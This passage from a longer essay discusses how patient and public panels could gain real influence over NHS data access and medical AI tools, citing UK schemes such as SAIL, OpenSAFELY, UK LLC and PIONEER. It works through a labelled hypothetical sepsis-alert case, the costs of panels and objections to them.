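Friesen and colleagues write about mental health patients, and their argument does not automatically apply to everyone whose scan is used to train a model. Most of those people have never experienced coercive treatment. But they may have had no choice about the use of their records, and the finished model could affect their care, so they have a reasonable claim to some say. Whether this gives any particular patient a right to a seat on a panel is less clear, since only a few of 57 million people could have one.

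If a patient panel studied an AI tool carefully and approved it unchanged, someone interested only in results might call the meetings a waste of money. A defender of the right to take part would reply that the patients had a chance to refuse. People who make that defence also need evidence, in their case that the patients really could have refused. Friesen and colleagues suggest examining how researchers share power, including whether patients were there at the start and whether any of them led the work.

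Measuring only the effect on research can also miss harm to the people involved. A mental health patient who helped to plan services in Scotland described how colleagues dismissed controversial remarks by muttering that the speaker was "not feeling very well". If the services had improved anyway, an evaluation of the services alone would have counted the involvement as a success. Such evaluations can also miss benefits. Jackson and colleagues argue that leaving out the effect on patients omits half of what involvement does. One of the asthma centre's patient leads said involvement had provided a way to do something productive despite the illness.

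### How poor involvement becomes evidence against involvement

Ocloo and Matthews describe a vicious cycle. When researchers doubt that patients have much to offer, they consult them late, about something minor. The patients change nothing important, an evaluation finds little benefit, and the next team puts in even less effort. Friesen and colleagues cite researchers who call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

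An average across projects can hide tokenistic involvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 AI projects consult patients after settling the design, and two of them change something important as a result. The other 20 consult patients early, and ten of them make an important change. Overall, patients made a difference in only 12% of projects, but the figure is 50% for projects that consulted them early and 2.5% for those that consulted them late.

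The gap would not prove that early involvement caused the changes, because researchers who consult patients early may be more willing to change their plans anyway. Supporters could also use the cycle to explain away every disappointing result by saying that the involvement was not good enough. To guard against this, an evaluator could, before looking at what changed, classify each project by when patients joined, what they saw and whether anyone had to reply to them. If well-run panels still made no difference, supporters could no longer blame tokenism and would have to defend involvement as a right or accept that it had failed.

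## What would give a panel real influence, and at what cost?

A panel that relies on a manager's goodwill can lose its influence when the manager leaves. Written powers and formal links to the people who decide are harder to take away. McKay and colleagues found that no single kind of public body was strong on all three of inclusion, informed deliberation and influence. They propose linking three kinds so that each makes up for what the others lack.

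### The linked model

The model is for research that trains AI on medical databases. It works as a loop:

1. A standing forum of citizens, chosen to resemble the population, discusses which uses of medical data are acceptable and looks at what came of earlier decisions.
2. The forum sends its conclusions to a patient group.
3. The patient group reviews them and turns them into advice specific enough for the NHS to follow.
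4. The patient group presses that advice on the data access committee.
5. The committee's lay members argue for the forum's recommendations when the committee decides.
6. In the other direction, committee members who are unsure about a request can ask for a public debate on the issue.
7. The patient group helps to plan a forum meeting on that subject.

Suppose the forum concludes that companies may train models on NHS scans only if the NHS shares in the benefit. That condition is too vague to apply to a contract. The patient group might turn it into a rule that hospitals supplying scans get the finished product at a discount, and the committee could then check each application for that discount.

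The committee has the final say because it controls access to the data, and the patient group can also disagree with the forum. Anyone who departs from a recommendation is expected to publicly explain why, and McKay and colleagues want all the bodies to publish their members, minutes and decisions. But they set no deadline for a reply and no penalty for a poor one, so the forum's power over a stubborn committee would come mostly from the threat of embarrassment. A lay member would also have the awkward duty of arguing for the forum's view even when they thought it was wrong, and would still have only one vote.

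Nobody appears to have built the whole loop, but several organisations have tried parts of it. In Wales, the SAIL Databank at Swansea University has for years linked a public panel to an access committee. SAIL holds anonymised health and other public service records, and set up its Consumer Panel in 2011. The panel had 16 members in 2020, according to Jones, Heys and colleagues in *Public Involvement & Engagement in the work of a data safe haven*. Three of them also sat on a separate review panel, alongside professionals from bodies such as the Welsh Government and the British Medical Association. Researchers cannot use any data without the review panel's approval, according to SAIL Databank's *Information Governance*.

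London has all three layers but weaker links between them. OneLondon's *Public Involvement Update 2025/26* (2026) describes a Citizens' Advisory Group of 100 Londoners, an access group of clinical and public representatives, and local data access committees that include patients. The access group recommends whether to approve a project, and a local committee decides. According to OneLondon's *Public recommendations on using health data for research published* (2024), the 100 citizens' recommendations on research data were helping to inform the design of London's secure data environment. In 2025/26 the citizens received newsletters, and some joined workshops, including one on how to explain opt-outs. OneLondon does not describe a way for a committee to send them a hard case.

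A jury can lead to a standing group, as happened with OpenSAFELY, the platform for analysing GP records that three juries backed in 2021. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY and the Co-produced Development of the Digital Critical Friend* (2025), from the Oxford team that runs the platform, describes the juries' support as conditional on continued public involvement. The institute then trained a public group called the Digital Critical Friends, which held its first workshop in April 2022 and now has ten members and meets monthly. According to OpenSAFELY, the group has a representative on the platform's own oversight group and, after pressing for more, two seats on a steering committee at NHS England, but both bodies only advise.

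### A pilot of the standing forum

The closest trial of a lasting citizens' forum was at the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which gives researchers access to data from studies that follow people for decades. Flaig and Garbovan (2026), in *Including seldom-heard voices in a novel, circular and reflective data learning model*, describe a Citizen Panel of 15 people. Half took part in the studies, and half came from groups that such research often misses. Over two rounds, the panel held six online meetings and two workshops, and audited the whole process for researchers to apply for data.

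Fifteen people are too few to represent the population, so the pilot tested whether a group could learn over time. Members did become more confident. Understanding Patient Data's *Q&A With Lidis Garbovan*, an interview with the panel's lead researcher, describes how members who had feared the subject would be too complex later proposed changes to the process.

The funding was due to end in August 2026. In *My Take on Being Part of the Citizen Panel*, one member, Blunden (2025), worried that people would say "great project" and then go back to business as usual. A forum that closes after two and a half years lasts much longer than a jury, but a model trained on the data could be in use even longer.

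### What each power has achieved

The best evidence on giving a panel a veto comes from PIONEER, a Birmingham research hub for data on emergency and other unplanned care. Its Data Trust Committee reviews every request, and only the public members vote. *PIONEER's public conscience* (Dowden, 2021) reports that the committee had 12 public members and that approval needed an 80% majority, a threshold they helped to choose. If all 12 vote, any three can block a request.

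By October 2021 the committee had considered 30 requests. It approved 20 immediately, gave three conditional approval, approved five only after changes, and rejected two. A third of the requests were therefore not approved immediately, which is a clearer effect than most panels can show. Dowden does not describe the rejected projects, so it is hard to judge whether the members were right to reject them. The committee formally only makes recommendations, but *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER, the HDR-UK Data Hub* (Gallier, Price and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol under which researchers get no data without the committee's support.

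Members of OpenSAFELY's oversight group can suggest agenda items, but the chair, the project's lead and the secretariat decide the agenda, according to the group's terms of reference (OpenSAFELY). Members have still raised awkward subjects. In June 2025, just after NHS England paused Foresight, some were concerned that the public would confuse it with OpenSAFELY, and the group asked NHS England to make clear that the two projects were unrelated. According to the same meeting's minutes, running AI on the platform would need the explicit support of stakeholders, including the group (OpenSAFELY, 2025). That could become a real constraint, but by October the team's plans for an AI version had no obvious source of UK funding (OpenSAFELY, 2025).

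SAIL's Consumer Panel has discussed AI since 2017, when researchers brought it a tool for identifying psychosis. In 2018 it considered software to estimate suicide risk. Jones and colleagues give examples of advice that shaped other projects, such as a study of parks and mental health, but report no change to either AI tool. They also acknowledge that SAIL wrote a new policy on public involvement without consulting the panel, because time was short. A panel with control of its own agenda could have insisted on discussing the policy.

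UK LLC has a separate public panel of six people who review applications. They read plain-English summaries, and researchers must also present their projects and answer questions. Campbell, Whitehorn and colleagues reported in *A public panel reviews applications and questions applicants* (2023) that the panel had reviewed 28 applications this way. Questioning an applicant is a good partial substitute for reading the full file, because members can ask about something the summary left out, but only if they suspect it is missing.

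A panel can gain influence when the organisation it advises gives reasoned replies to its recommendations. UK LLC told its Citizen Panel which recommendations it could implement, which it could not, and which needed more discussion, and members could then challenge the answers. As a result, UK LLC redrew its map of the application process to show every stage from application to published findings. The panel also recommended that government analysts should get fast-track access only in a national emergency or when they could show an urgent need. Understanding Patient Data says this recommendation helped to shape discussions, which is a weaker result than changing a rule.

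Even a responsive organisation can leave members unsure what they have achieved. *Blueprint for Co-production*, an evaluation led by a panel member, drew on interviews with six members and six staff. It found that the panel had substantial influence but that poor feedback made this hard for members to see.

Quick replies to advisers are possible. On 26 March 2026, NHS England updated its data advisers on some of the points they had raised about OpenSAFELY applications two weeks earlier, according to its *AGD minutes 26th March 2026* (2026).

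Published minutes can show that a decision was close, as NHS England's did for the eight projects its advisers considered after the Foresight pause. OpenSAFELY's oversight group publishes brief minutes, but the chair can hold a closed discussion and keep that part private. For the public to learn that a member disagreed there, the member would need permission to publish a separate statement.

The power to require a review could give a panel influence. UK LLC's Citizen Panel examined a process that was already running, which is close to what a panel would need to do with a hospital's AI tool. But UK LLC had set up the panel for that purpose, and a panel most needs the power to require a review when the organisation does not want one.

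| Power | How far organisations have tried it | What these examples lack |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | In full, over access to data | A veto over buying or using an AI tool |
| Setting the agenda | In part | A right to add an item against the organisation's wishes |
| Seeing unedited papers | In part | A right to a tool's complete test results |
| Reasoned reply | In full, for UK LLC's panel | A fixed deadline |
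| Publishing dissent | In part | A decision that changed because of it |
| Requiring a review | Only at the organisation's invitation | A panel's right to start one |

### A hypothetical case: the sepsis alert

This case and all its numbers are invented. A company asks a hospital trust for the records of 200,000 emergency patients to train software that warns staff about sepsis. The trust's panel of 12 patients and members of the public holds all six powers.

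| Step | The panel's power | The record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data request | Veto | The vote, the reasons and any conditions |
| Design | Adding questions to the agenda | The developer's answer to each question |
| Testing | Seeing the full test report | A list of the papers members received |
| Decision to use the alert | A reasoned reply within 30 days, and published dissent | The advice, the reply and the dissent |
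| Six months | Requiring a review | The request and the findings |
| First annual review | A reasoned reply within 30 days | Each original condition, marked as met or not |

The panel approves the data request by 11 votes to one, on condition that the company reports results separately for patients who need an interpreter. During design, members ask how the software will handle symptoms that staff record late, and the company replies that late entries are rare.

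The test report covers 10,000 admissions, including 400 patients with sepsis. At the higher threshold, the software catches 280 of them and raises 600 false alarms. At the lower threshold, it catches 320 and raises 1,200 false alarms. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 15 false alarms for each extra case caught. Nine of the 12 panel members think this is worthwhile and recommend the lower threshold.

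The trust refuses, and the chief nurse explains within three weeks that the wards can respond properly to about three alerts a day. Over a year, the higher threshold would produce an average of 2.4 alerts a day, and the lower one 4.2. Two members publish a dissent arguing that the trust should hire more nurses. The panel has lost, but anyone can check the trust's answer, and the panel can raise the matter again if staffing improves.

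Six months later, the alert has caught 10 of 20 sepsis cases among patients who needed an interpreter. At its usual rate, it would have caught 14. Chance alone would produce a result this poor about one time in 20, so a manager could reasonably want to wait for more data. The panel requires a review instead. Staff read the 10 missed cases and find that nurses often recorded symptoms only after an interpreter arrived, hours into the visit. The trust tells nurses to check these patients without waiting for an alert.

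By the annual review the figure is 20 out of 40, which would happen by chance less than one time in 100. The panel recommends ending the contract unless the company fixes the problem. The medical director agrees but keeps the alert on for now, because it still helps most patients. These figures are available only because of the condition the panel attached to the original data request.

No panel described so far has followed one tool through all these steps. PIONEER's committee would cover only the data request, while a panel like Stanford's would do most of its work before the decision to use the alert.

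### What it would cost

Payments to members would be a small part of the cost. In *A novel protocol for a "Citizen Panel"*, Garbovan, Idemudia and colleagues set out UK LLC's protocol, which offers members at least £25 an hour for meetings and £15 for each task beforehand. At those rates, a two-hour meeting of 12 people with one task each would cost £780. The six steps of the sepsis case would cost £4,680 if each took one meeting. By comparison, Barts Health charges £2,000 to process a data application.

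Staff cost much more. In 2020 SAIL's department had a full-time officer for public involvement, a full-time researcher on information governance and engagement, and an associate director leading the work. These staff also did much other work, so only part of their cost belongs to the panel. Members give a lot of time too. SAIL's 16 members met for four full days a year, a total of 64 days if everyone attended. PIONEER's committee met fortnightly and had to recruit more members because busy periods put so much pressure on the existing ones.

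Some panels save money by not paying their members. In NHS Scotland's *Testimonials of Lay Representatives on HSC PBPP* (2021), one member of the national panel that decides on access to health data says that all its members "give their time freely". Members then bear the cost of taking part, including any wages they lose to attend.

The standing forum is the most expensive part of McKay and colleagues' model, though they give no figures. They accept that many projects could not pay for one and suggest, as a "provocation", a single national panel on medical AI that projects could use at cost. They wanted a body like NHSX to lead a consultation on the idea. If 100 people met monthly on UK LLC's terms, paying them would cost £78,000 a year. A national service could afford that, but recruitment, facilitators, interpreters and expert witnesses would add to the cost.

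### Four objections

Researchers worry most about delay. Garbovan and colleagues accept that a panel's findings could make data harder or more complicated to get. Patients could die if a sepsis alert is introduced six months late, and those patients are not represented on the panel.

But a panel that meets often can decide quickly, and PIONEER's approved two-thirds of requests without asking for anything more. Review can also speed up other decisions. According to HDR UK's *How PIONEER has developed a sustainable operating model*, it has made Caldicott Guardians, the senior staff who protect confidential information, more confident about approving access. GPs' representatives, who are professionals rather than lay members, took eight days to advise on one OpenSAFELY application, according to NHS England's *PAG minutes 30 June 2026* (2026). The consortium behind Foresight took an average of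 a month to approve a project, and Foresight then spent well over a year on hold. A lay panel might not have prevented that delay, but skipping outside review evidently did not save time.

The weak democratic mandate is a more serious problem, especially for a veto. Nobody elected PIONEER's 12 members, and three of them could stop research that most people in Birmingham would support. The professionals on data access committees are not elected either, but they answer to an organisation that is accountable to ministers.

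Imperial College Health Partners' *Londoners expect more join-up of their health and care data with conditions* describes a four-day deliberation in which participants sensibly asked for both a continuing citizens' group and elected politicians, such as members of the London Assembly, to scrutinise how data is used. A panel could keep its veto under such an arrangement if elected representatives could overrule it publicly and give their reasons. OneLondon has created the citizens' group, but its account of 2025/26 doesn't mention a role for the Assembly.

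Panels can also come to share the interests of the organisation they advise. SAIL lists "acting as advocates for data linkage research" among its Consumer Panel's roles, a role that is hard to combine with deciding whether a project should go ahead. UK LLC paid for its Citizen Panel to become a co-applicant on a large research grant. That gave members more status, but also a reason to stay on good terms with UK LLC.

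Fixed terms and an outside chair would help protect a panel from capture. An academic from another university chairs the Digital Critical Friends, for example. The best protection may be to include people who are likely to object. OpenSAFELY's oversight group includes GP representatives and a member from medConfidential, the campaign group that complained about Foresight. Critics can be captured too, but it takes longer, and their supporters are more likely to notice.

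A powerful panel could make it unclear who is responsible for harm. If members choose the alert threshold and a patient dies after the system misses their sepsis, the hospital might blame the panel, whose members have neither clinical training nor insurance. OpenSAFELY avoids this by leaving legal decisions about data with its controllers, including NHS England. GP practices with legitimate concerns can also switch off access to their records, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*.

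A hospital could divide the work in a similar way. The panel would advise on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case, and the hospital would choose the threshold and answer for it. A veto fits this division less well, because patients can also die when a panel blocks a good tool. Panel members with a veto should therefore have to publish their reasons, as the hospital does. A doctor who thinks the alert has become dangerous should be able to switch it off without waiting for the panel to meet.
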